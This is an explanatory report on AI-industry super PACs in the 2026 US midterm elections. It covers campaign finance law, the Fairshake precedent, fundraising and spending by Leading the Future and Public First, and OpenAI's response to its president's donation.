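# AI Super PACs in the 2026 US Midterm Elections

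## What a super PAC is and why AI rules became an election issue

In the US midterm elections on November 3, 2026, two rival networks of political committees spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates because of what those candidates might do about artificial intelligence. Leading the Future, funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The Public First network wants stronger safeguards and has opposed attempts to cancel state AI laws. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Both sides work mainly through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they give nothing to candidates and do not coordinate with them.

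### What voters decided in 2026

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters fill all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 in the Senate, and most states elect a governor and a legislature at the same time. President Donald Trump's Republican Party controlled both chambers before the November 2026 election, with 53 senators, but lost both. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that Democrats will take over the Senate early in 2027.

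The majority party in each chamber of Congress chairs the committees and largely decides which bills come to a vote. It usually cannot pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. An AI law would almost certainly require a bipartisan compromise, according to *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), by the public radio network NPR. An industry that wants a law from Congress therefore has good reason to seek support in both parties.

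Each party chooses its candidate for a seat in a primary, an election held some months before the general election. In a safe seat, one that a single party is almost certain to win, that party's primary usually decides who goes to Congress. New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary there on June 23 effectively chose the next member. Primaries draw fewer voters than general elections, and many of the candidates are little known, so a few million dollars of advertising can have a large effect.

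### From donor to advertisement

Federal law treats money that a donor gives to a candidate differently from money that outsiders spend on the candidate's behalf. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025), an individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle, and corporations could give candidates nothing. But in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down mandatory limits on campaign spending for everyone except presidential candidates who take public funds.

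Until January 2010, corporations and unions could not use their own money for advertisements urging a vote for or against a candidate. The Supreme Court ended that ban, by five votes to four, in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*. The case concerned independent expenditures, which are funds spent urging voters to elect or defeat a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

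Two months later, a federal appeals court struck down the $5,000 limit on what each person could give to SpeechNow.org, a group that wanted to pool its members' money for such advertisements. *Citizens United* had held that the government has no anti-corruption interest in limiting independent expenditures. The judges reasoned that gifts to a group that makes only independent expenditures therefore "cannot corrupt or create the appearance of corruption", as quoted in a case summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes the reports of federal political committees. They concluded that without a danger of corruption, nothing justified the limit. They upheld the disclosure rules because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about a candidate.

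SpeechNow planned to take money only from individuals. Corporations became able to donate that July, when the FEC considered the two rulings together and told two other groups that they could raise unlimited sums for independent spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that Congress has never passed a law formally recognizing super PACs.

The legal theory depends on the spending being independent, which roughly means that the spender and the campaign may not discuss strategy or timing. The FEC has since made exceptions. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025), a critical study by a group that wants tighter rules, describes opinions that let candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing and on text messages asking for donations. Political parties now have even more freedom to coordinate, because in June 2026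 the Supreme Court removed the limits on what they may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The 2026 campaign was already well under way, and the Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026) raises the possibility that the ruling will matter more from 2028 on.

In the Leading the Future network, a donor such as Andreessen Horowitz gives to the parent super PAC, which passes money to an affiliate, Think Big for Democratic candidates or American Mission for Republican ones. The affiliate then pays for television time, mail or text messages about a particular candidate. Primary voters see advertisements from their party's affiliate, whose name refers to neither AI nor the parent. Anyone who wants to find the original donor has to read the affiliate's filings and then the parent's.

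Those filings follow two schedules, and the one for spending is fast. A super PAC that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report it within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*. Each report lists the payee, the amount, the purpose and the candidate supported or opposed. Someone from the committee must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was independent, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports*.

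Super PACs disclose their donors' names more slowly, in quarterly or monthly reports. The FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* shows that the last report before the general election covered money received through October 14. A committee could spend a gift that arrived on October 15 on advertisements until the polls closed, and it did not have to name the donor until December 3. Primaries have the same delay. A committee that filed monthly reported on June 20 the money it had received through May, so it could spend money received in June on the Manhattan primary and name those donors on July 20.

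A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named for the section of the tax code that exempts it, can keep its donors secret. Such groups exist for advocacy and may do some election work, but they are not political committees. A nonprofit that pays for election advertisements must report the spending to the FEC, but it must name only the donors who earmarked money for that purpose. It can also give to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit as the donor but not the people or companies that funded it. Election spending by such groups is therefore called dark money. Public First Action does not disclose its donors. The public knows of Anthropic's $20 million because Anthropic announced it. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), a spokesman said the gift was restricted to educating the public about AI policy and was not for political purposes.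 Leading the Future has a nonprofit of the same type, Build American AI. Congress came close to requiring more disclosure in 2010, when the DISCLOSE Act passed the House but failed in the Senate, where 57 votes were not enough to end debate.

For most of the 2026 campaign, the FEC could not enforce these rules. The commission has six seats and needs four members to act. It fell below four at the end of April 2025 and later shrank to two. Staff kept publishing reports and flagging errors, but the commission could not approve enforcement actions, and its backlog passed 300 cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. The FEC can fine a committee for a late quarterly report under a routine program. Late 24-hour and 48-hour reports fall outside that program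 and go through ordinary enforcement, as the FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)* notes, so the commission could not enforce the reporting rules that matter most in the last weeks of a race. The law stayed in force, and a commission with a quorum can still pursue violations from 2026. The Senate was due to vote on December 7 on two nominees who would restore the quorum.

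### Fairshake in 2024

Companies were slow to use the freedom that *Citizens United* gave them. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, puts their reported spending on federal elections at $184 million in the 2022 cycle and $461 million in 2024. Cryptocurrency companies supplied more than a third of the 2024 total, much of it through a super PAC called Fairshake.

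Fairshake raised $260 million, while AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby that had been the largest of the established interest groups, raised $87 million and the usual runner-up, a real estate group, raised $20 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*. Fairshake's money came from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple, from Andreessen Horowitz, and from others in the industry. Its affiliate Defend American Jobs supported Republicans, and another affiliate, Protect Progress, supported Democrats. The network spent about $10 million each on two Democratic Senate candidates, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, and both won.

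Fairshake spent most heavily against a few opponents. In February 2024 it spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, who lost her primary. In Ohio it spent $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno unseat Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chair of the Senate banking committee and a critic of the industry. The advertisements in these states barely mentioned crypto. They attacked Porter's integrity and praised Moreno's family and his views on energy, as Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024) described. A former Coinbase employee quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) said that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto and that the point was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection."

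It is unclear how much Porter opposed the crypto industry. Bloomberg reported that she had voted against bills the industry wanted, while Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, wrote that she had taken no real position on crypto at the time. Either way, the attack warned other candidates. In Nevada's Senate race, where crypto committees spent nothing, both candidates added friendly language about crypto to their websites, and a person familiar with Fairshake told Bloomberg that its backers counted this as a success.

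It is harder to say whether Fairshake decided elections. Mueller found that 61 of the 65 races Fairshake entered also drew money from AIPAC, its super PAC or its employees. Two people with knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told her that it followed AIPAC into races that looked certain to be won, which Fairshake denies. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates and would have been involved in most races anyway. The timing of the spending against Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat who lost his primary, is stronger evidence. AIPAC's super PAC began spending in mid-May and spent $9.9 million, while Fairshake started a month later, spent $2.1 million and afterwards took partial credit. Ohio is better evidence of Fairshake's power, because AIPAC did not spend against Brown. But Trump won Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, which would have put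 any Democratic senator there in trouble.

These doubts did little to hurt Fairshake's reputation. In 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, and several members Fairshake had helped elect sat on the committees that drafted it. Leading the Future adopted Fairshake's method and brought in some of the same people. Josh Vlasto, who spoke for Fairshake in 2024, is one of Leading the Future's two leaders. Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway have funded both groups, although in 2024 Conway called the decision to back Moreno "short sighted and stupid" and said he would stop giving to Fairshake.

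### Why AI companies had a stake

Crypto companies had spent heavily when Congress was about to write the first rules for their industry. AI companies were approaching the same point, with much more money at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion by September 2026 and were preparing to go public, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

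State governments acted first. In 2025 alone, 38 states enacted laws on AI, according to The Nation (2026). These laws include New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A company that offers the same model nationwide has to comply with all of these laws, so the strictest may determine what it does everywhere.

Only Congress can pass a law to replace state AI laws. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, a national minimum that states remain free to exceed, or a ceiling, which overrides any stricter state law. It can also forbid states to regulate without setting any federal rules. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, calls this last option "preempting with nothing" and told CNBC that members of both parties oppose it.

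By the summer of 2026, Republicans in Congress had tried and failed several times to preempt state AI laws, and there was no general federal law on AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the center-left tech industry policy group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that the main dispute so far had been whether to spend much time on federal AI legislation, and that few people were putting effort into writing standards before the midterms. That left the job of writing them to the Congress to be elected in November.

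## How much was raised and spent

AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by technology writer Molly White. Other totals for AI money published during the campaign ranged from $43 million to more than $300 million. Most of the totals can be correct because some writers reported what the groups said they had raised, while others added up donations or election spending from public filings. A few totals also included state races or the crypto industry.

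### What companies gave to super PACs

Public Citizen counts corporate money from every industry. In June, Claypool found that corporations had given $517 million through March 2026, already above the 2024 record of $461 million. Crypto companies gave $189 million, AI and Big Tech companies $60 million, and online betting companies $46 million. Together they gave $294 million (the individual figures are rounded), or 57% of the corporate total. Another three months of filings brought that total to $646 million, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

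These sums are donations, whether or not the committees spent them, although Public Citizen describes them as spending. Claypool searched FEC data for contributions of $5,000 or more from for-profit companies to super PACs and to hybrid PACs, which keep a separate account for limited gifts to candidates. The method leaves out individual donors, nonprofits, trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce, and state committees that do not report to the FEC. The total therefore omits Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action and the $65 million that Meta set aside for state races.

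The AI figure depends heavily on how one donation is classified. Claypool lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz to Leading the Future, which is five-sixths of the total he attributes to AI and Big Tech companies. Transformer, a publication on AI politics, instead lists $25 million each from the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, in its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which it compiles from FEC filings. If the money was theirs personally, AI and Big Tech companies gave only about $10 million through March. The total for all industries would then drop to about $467 million, barely above the 2024 record, although the second count would still easily beat that record.

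Claypool's method also excludes the $25 million that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future, because they gave it as individuals. The $60 million figure is too low as a measure of how much the AI industry put into the election, since for that purpose it hardly matters whether a founder or the founder's firm made the donation.

AI companies do not seem to have driven the increase in the second quarter. The largest recipients of the additional $129 million were MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC; Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group; and Win for America, the online betting industry's super PAC. Win for America follows Fairshake's model. By the end of March it had received $43 million, all from companies, including $19.5 million each from FanDuel and DraftKings. Public Citizen counts this as federal election money because Win for America reports to the FEC. But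 Claypool cites reports that the group planned to focus on state legislatures and pass money to super PACs working in the states.

### What the AI groups raised

In early July, CNBC reported that the two AI networks had together raised more than $200 million, by their own account. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had announced more than $140 million by April. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First Action announced more than $80 million at the end of June, including $20 million that it said had arrived in the previous ten days.

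In early July, the super PACs' reported receipts were well over $100 million below the amount announced. Citation Needed's *Networks*, a page of White's tracker, put them at $75.8 million for Leading the Future and its affiliates and $9.2 million for Public First's super PACs.

Nonprofits account for part of the gap. In January, Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million in cash. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site, reported that both figures included its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The lead super PAC alone raised $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), and began 2026 with $39.3 million, according to Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026). In December, it had sent a total of $10 million to its two main affiliates. Even if they had not yet spent any of it, about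 $20 million of the announced cash must have been held elsewhere, most likely by the network's nonprofit, Build American AI.

Some of the announced money may also have been promised rather than received. Fellowship PAC, a crypto super PAC, pledged to spend at least $100 million, but Claypool found only $11 million in receipts. In March 2026, Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that supports the White House's AI policy, pledged more than $100 million for the midterms. Leading the Future did receive another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. It started the second quarter with $51.1 million. During that quarter it transferred $20 million to its affiliates, and it finished with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Apart from the transfers, it took in only about $400,000 more than it paid out.

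For Public First, the gap between $80 million and $9.2 million has more to do with restrictions on the money. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's donations, which could not go toward elections, had reached $40 million by August. A large part of the nonprofit's money was therefore never available for campaign advertising.

According to White's July figures, Public First's super PACs had spent $20.8 million on candidates, more than twice what they had reported receiving. This is probably because super PACs report donations more slowly than spending. By August, after the committees had filed their midyear reports, Tech Influence Watch put total receipts for AI-focused PACs at $107 million.

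Adding up each committee's receipts overstates the total because it counts transfers between committees twice. By mid-October, Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, had raised $25 million, of which $24.5 million came from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). The only other donor listed was Ron Conway, who gave $500,000.

### What they spent

The spending counts agree much more closely. CNBC found that the two networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June. In mid-July, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, put the total for AI-focused super PACs at $43.3 million. White's figures for the two networks add up to $45.5 million.

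Her tracker's total had reached $55.5 million by August and $79 million by the day after the election. It includes committees outside both networks, such as Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives founded in June to oppose Leading the Future.

Most of the money went to primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on the fight over one candidate, Alex Bores, in Manhattan. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races. Sledge calculated that 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The remaining $21 million or so of the final $79 million would have to cover Public First's general-election spending, the smaller committees and the last week of the campaign.

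"Spent" can also mean all money leaving a committee's account. Leading the Future had spent $24.4 million in this sense by the end of March, including $20 million it gave to its two affiliates, but it had made no independent expenditures of its own, according to Transformer. CNBC's similar figure of about $24 million measures something different, the network's spending on primaries by the end of June. Think Big had paid out $23.1 million by mid-October, but its independent expenditures for the whole campaign came to $18.8 million, so at least $4.3 million must have gone to other things.

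Some totals are higher because they include spending on state races. On June 12, the Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) put spending by 17 committees at more than $54 million, about $10 million above CNBC's total for the end of June. The project, which campaigns against the power of large tech companies, uses tax records as well as FEC filings. By August it had counted more than $20 million in AI money in state races, mostly from Meta and Google. Federal trackers such as Tech Influence Watch leave that spending out of their totals for congressional races.

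*Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (Moore, 2026) reports the highest total, $321 million, which 14 federal and state super PACs had raised from the AI and crypto industries by May. The crypto committees among them had far more money than the AI ones.

The table lists the main figures in order of the period they cover. Entries marked "own figure" are amounts the groups announced and may include pledges. Receipts are donations that appear in public filings.

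| Source | Period | Amount | What it measures | State races or nonprofits | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTUS | Second half of 2025 | $125 million | Raised, own figure | Includes nonprofits | Leading the Future network |
| Claypool | Through March 2026 | $60 million | Receipts from companies | Neither | AI and Big Tech companies, mostly to Leading the Future |
| Moore | As of May | $321 million | Receipts | Includes state super PACs | AI and crypto super PACs |
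| Tech Oversight Project | As of June 12 | More than $237 million raised, $54 million spent | Receipts and expenditures | Probably includes state races | 17 AI-related committees |
| CNBC | Through June | More than $200 million | Raised, own figures | Includes nonprofits | Both camps |
| CNBC | Through June | $44 million | Expenditures | Neither | Both camps |
| WYSU | As of mid-July | $43.3 million | Expenditures | Neither | AI-focused super PACs |
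| Jenkins | As of August | $107 million raised, $55.5 million spent | Receipts and expenditures | Neither | Both camps and smaller groups |
| Sledge | Primaries only | $50.7 million | Expenditures | Neither | Both camps |
| Sataua | As of November 4 | $79 million | Expenditures | Neither | Both camps and smaller groups |

### AI money beside crypto and party money

Crypto groups had far more cash than the AI groups. According to Moore, Fairshake and its affiliates held $170.4 million at the end of March, about as much as the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans. Leading the Future's main committee held $51.1 million.

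A set of crypto and AI PACs had together spent at least $100 million by July 28, according to *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* (Duong, 2026), and the AI groups' share was probably about half. Crypto and AI spending then diverged. Defend American Jobs, the Republican affiliate of the crypto super PAC Fairshake, spent $72.5 million on general-election races alone, according to the *Scorecard* (2026) from PaidForPolitics, a website that tallies outside spending from FEC filings. That is nearly as much as all the AI groups spent on congressional races in the entire cycle.

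The party super PACs spent even more. The Senate Leadership Fund spent $345.1 million on 14 general-election races, more than four times the AI groups' $79 million. WinSenate, which supports Democrats, spent $281.5 million on 11. PaidForPolitics counted $3.2 billion in outside spending on general-election races with a declared winner and another $777.4 million on primaries. The AI groups' spending was about 2% of the combined total. In the primaries, however, the two AI networks accounted for about one in every 15 dollars of outside spending, and they concentrated it on a few races.

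AI executives also gave large sums to MAGA Inc., which does not focus on AI. The Brockmans donated $25 million, as much as they gave Leading the Future. Tools for Humanity, an eye-scanning company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $5 million a few days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, also gave $5 million. These gifts total $35 million, about a tenth of the $342 million that MAGA Inc. had raised by Claypool's June count. Moore also names Andreessen and Horowitz as MAGA Inc. donors. OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' political activities.

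Outsiders can't tell how much of this money was given because of AI. Musk and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz have many other interests that depend on the federal government, and a donor may simply want access to the president. Totals for AI super PACs leave these donations out, so they understate what people in the industry spent on politics in 2026. Claypool cites a *New York Times* estimate that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders alone gave $115.5 million across all political causes.

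### Balances at the end of the campaign

Super PACs had until December 3 to report what they raised and spent through November 23. MAGA Inc. began 2026 with $304.4 million, took in another $170.3 million and paid out $471.2 million, which left $3.5 million, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

MAGA Inc. spent only $42.4 million of that on independent expenditures in its own name. It gave $265 million to No Going Back PAC, a group formed in September, and about $61.5 million to another new group, Safety & Affordability PAC, according to *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026). No Going Back PAC then spent $269.9 million on general-election races, so it ranks near the top of a list of groups by independent expenditures, with MAGA Inc. far below. Adding the totals for MAGA Inc. and No Going Back PAC counts the $265 million twice, and the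 totals for Leading the Future and Think Big overlap in the same way.

The committees that buy advertising for the AI networks kept little in reserve. Think Big had $1.9 million on October 14. Public First's lead super PAC had $494,000 at the end of June, after raising $3.4 million in the previous three months, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Building the Future, the Leading the Future affiliate that promotes data centers, had reported no receipts as of September 30, according to Transformer. It later spent $2.5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina.

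Leading the Future's network as a whole still had $34 million in cash in October, according to Sledge's analysis, which Sataua cites. At most $28 million of that can have gone to congressional races, because the final $79 million is $28 million more than the two networks had spent on primaries. That difference also includes spending by Public First and the smaller committees. Unless Leading the Future spent heavily on state races or overhead in the last weeks, it finished the campaign with at least $6 million, and probably a good deal more, for the next one.

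## Leading the Future and the case for one national rulebook

Leading the Future's backers set it up to help elect members of Congress who will replace state AI laws with a single national framework. They announced the network in August 2025 and put $100 million toward it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Earlier that summer the Senate had stripped a preemption provision from a larger bill, so the industry knew it did not have the votes.

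### The argument for a national framework

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an edge. A developer that has to check each new model against dozens of frequently amended laws will release it later or leave features out, while a Chinese competitor answers to one national government. In its launch statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with anyone who supports them.

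Supporters also worry about small firms, because much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. Finding out what 38 states' new laws require costs a ten-person startup almost as much as it costs Google, which can spread the bill over far more revenue. Large companies may even gain from complicated rules that keep smaller rivals out. This argument applies to some state laws more than others. New York's RAISE Act covers only large developers, so it doesn't require a startup that builds an app on another company's model to publish anything. A law covering every business that uses AI to screen job applicants would burden the startup more.

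Another argument for federal rules is that they would be more democratic, because voters in every state elect members of Congress. If developers build every product to satisfy the strictest state, that state's legislature in effect makes rules for people who cannot vote in its elections.

The network's two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, defended its election spending as a response to organized opponents. In a joint statement to the *Wall Street Journal*, they described "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down, keep American workers from benefiting and create "a patchwork of regulation". They called their own side "the counterforce". On this view, people who expect strict AI laws to do harm have as much right to help elect lawmakers who agree with them as people who want those laws.

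The vast force that Moffatt and Vlasto described did not yet exist in campaign funding. Sledge reports that Public First launched months later to counter Leading the Future. Its super PACs never came close to raising as much as Leading the Future's network. Moffatt and Vlasto's claim was stronger in the state capitols, where advocates of regulation were winning.

### Leaders and structure

Moffatt is a Republican operative. Vlasto came from the crypto network Fairshake. He had earlier been press secretary to Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, which reproduces a Wikipedia entry, reports that Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, held talks with OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, before the launch. The first backers also included the investors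 Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity.

The network's affiliates do the campaigning. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of Molly White's tracker, American Mission has spent $16.3 million on races involving Republicans, slightly less than Think Big has spent on races involving Democrats. Building the Future, the data center affiliate, began advertising only in mid-October 2026.

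The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on the issue itself. In October 2025 it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, according to a person familiar with the plans cited in Axios's *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Most state legislatures meet in the first months of the year, so the ads would run while they considered new AI bills. Moffatt and Vlasto said they would promote the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities, and challenge "misinformation" from ideological groups.

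Build American AI also organizes what it presents as grassroots support. White's tracker describes this work as an effort to make the industry's agenda look broadly popular. Because the nonprofit's donors are secret, the public cannot judge how real that support is from who funds it. The FEC's totals for independent expenditures also exclude the group's issue advertisements.

### Who paid

The lead super PAC (FEC committee C00916114) has raised $75.1 million, and four people gave $75 million of it in six gifts of $12.5 million each. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave on August 22, 2025, a few days before the launch, and again on February 11, 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave once, on September 12, 2025. Citation Needed lists less than $1 million in other gifts to the whole network.

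Claypool credited the founders' $50 million to their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, as did Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. This is the same money, because the committee's total is too small to include a second set of gifts that large. The firm's name may also appear in the filings, because federal rules attribute a partnership's contribution to both the partnership and its partners. Judging by the named donors, the money was personal, so Public Citizen's total for corporate donations is probably about $50 million too high.

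The Brockmans did not give a second $25 million. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million in all, and in February 2026 it told the *New York Times* the rest would arrive by the end of March. They gave nothing in the first half of the year, and White's tracker shows no later gift. In June, Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time." The public learned of this only when the *Times* obtained the message and reported on it at the end of September.

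If the network counted the couple's pledge in the total it said it had raised, $25 million of that total never existed.

### Choosing candidates in both parties

According to *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the network said it would support candidates from either party who favored a national framework and oppose politicians who held the industry back. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) described the network's targets as candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or limits on data centers, such as a moratorium on building them.

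White's tracker counts $37.3 million in independent expenditures by the network on 50 candidates. About half, $18.8 million, supported Republicans, and $10.3 million supported Democrats. The network spent the remaining $8.2 million opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a Democrat in Manhattan.

It spent the most supporting Darline Graham, with $5.2 million in South Carolina's Senate race. It spent an average of about $500,000 supporting each of the other 48 candidates. It spent more than $1 million each on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois and Ben McAdams in Utah, all Democrats trying to return to the House. It also spent more than $1 million each on Ritchie Torres, a sitting congressman from the Bronx, and Julia Letlow, a Republican running for the Senate in Louisiana.

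In the general election the network spent modestly and mostly in safe seats. Sledge reads this as a retreat and quotes Claypool's view that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centers. The choice could also be strategic, since a candidate in a safe seat is almost sure to win and may stay in Congress for decades, so a group that wants allies there has little reason to spend on close races. The network's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in the summer that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." But the network had spent far more freely in contested primaries, so public anger probably had some effect too.

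Supporting both parties angered the White House. In October 2025 a person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that it was "inexplicable" and "a slap in the face" for any company to fund a former Schumer aide who was working to elect Democrats. The quarrel was over control of Congress and had little to do with AI policy. When the network launched, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its position would mostly match that of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. Some of its donors, including the Brockmans, also donated to Trump.

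Trump needed Republicans to keep their majorities, but the industry needed a law that could pass whichever party won. After Democrats took both chambers, the network's decision to support some of them looked prudent.

### Innovation Council Action

Trump's allies responded with their own group. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, announced in late March 2026 that it would spend $100 million on the midterms to promote the administration's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Taylor Budowich, who runs it, founded MAGA Inc. and was deputy White House chief of staff until September 2025, as Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reported. Sacks endorsed the group. Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*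 reported that the group would support candidates who favored deregulation and oppose those who wanted stricter rules.

Innovation Council Action planned to score lawmakers on how far they supported Trump's AI agenda and to use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose, Axios reported. A Democrat who wanted a national framework could expect money from Leading the Future but would have had trouble scoring well with Innovation Council Action.

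Almost three months after the announcement, the group had no recorded election spending. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no election advertisements or gifts to other federal committees in federal and state records, and no advertising on Meta or Google. By then, Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million and Public First more than $13 million, and many primaries were over.

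On April 29 an officer of the nonprofit filed papers to dissolve it, then withdrew them 11 minutes later. The next day he filed to close Innovation Council PAC, a committee formed the previous October that listed the same website as the nonprofit. A spokesperson told Transformer that reports of the group's spending plans remained accurate and that the plans had never involved that PAC. A YouTube video the group had posted praising American AI companies had 15 views.

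Innovation Council Action may have spent money on advocacy that did not appear in election records, since a nonprofit reports its overall spending only in an annual tax return. It may also have been waiting for the general election. Even so, the $100 million was a pledge and does not count as money spent on the midterms.

### OpenAI's distance from its president's donation

Most coverage of Leading the Future mentioned OpenAI because Brockman is the company's president. Some employees criticized his donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post about the issue on June 1, 2026.

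OpenAI's post *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It added that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations. OpenAI wrote that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI." It also called on groups that advocate on AI to be clear about their policy views, be honest about whom they represent, and avoid astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a popular movement). OpenAI did not accuse Leading the Future of failing on any of these points, although critics make much the same complaint about Build American AI.

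The denial does not mention gifts to advocacy nonprofits. In September, Campaign Legal Center listed OpenAI among AI developers, executives and investors that had together given more than $180 million to industry super PACs and dark money groups. That total combines companies with individuals, so it does not show that OpenAI itself gave anything. Lehane's talks before the launch suggest that the company knew about the project early on, but they do not contradict a statement that it had no role in running the network in 2026.

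Brockman sent his message about the second donation ten days after the post. He told staff he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. He had already said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions. In July, some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance. The Alliance later attributed Brockman's change of mind to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and his own explanation largely supports that.

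Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in an October interview for the launch of Politico's technology newsletter, Decoded. He said AI companies' spending on midterm candidates was clearly not working, according to InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of Politico's article. He did not think money in politics would make people feel better about AI, and he said many in the industry did not understand what worried the public. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of the interview, adds that he no longer gives to any candidate because AI has become so politically charged and OpenAI increasingly works with government. Asked how to stop the industry's political arms race, he said he did not know and had no power to do so.

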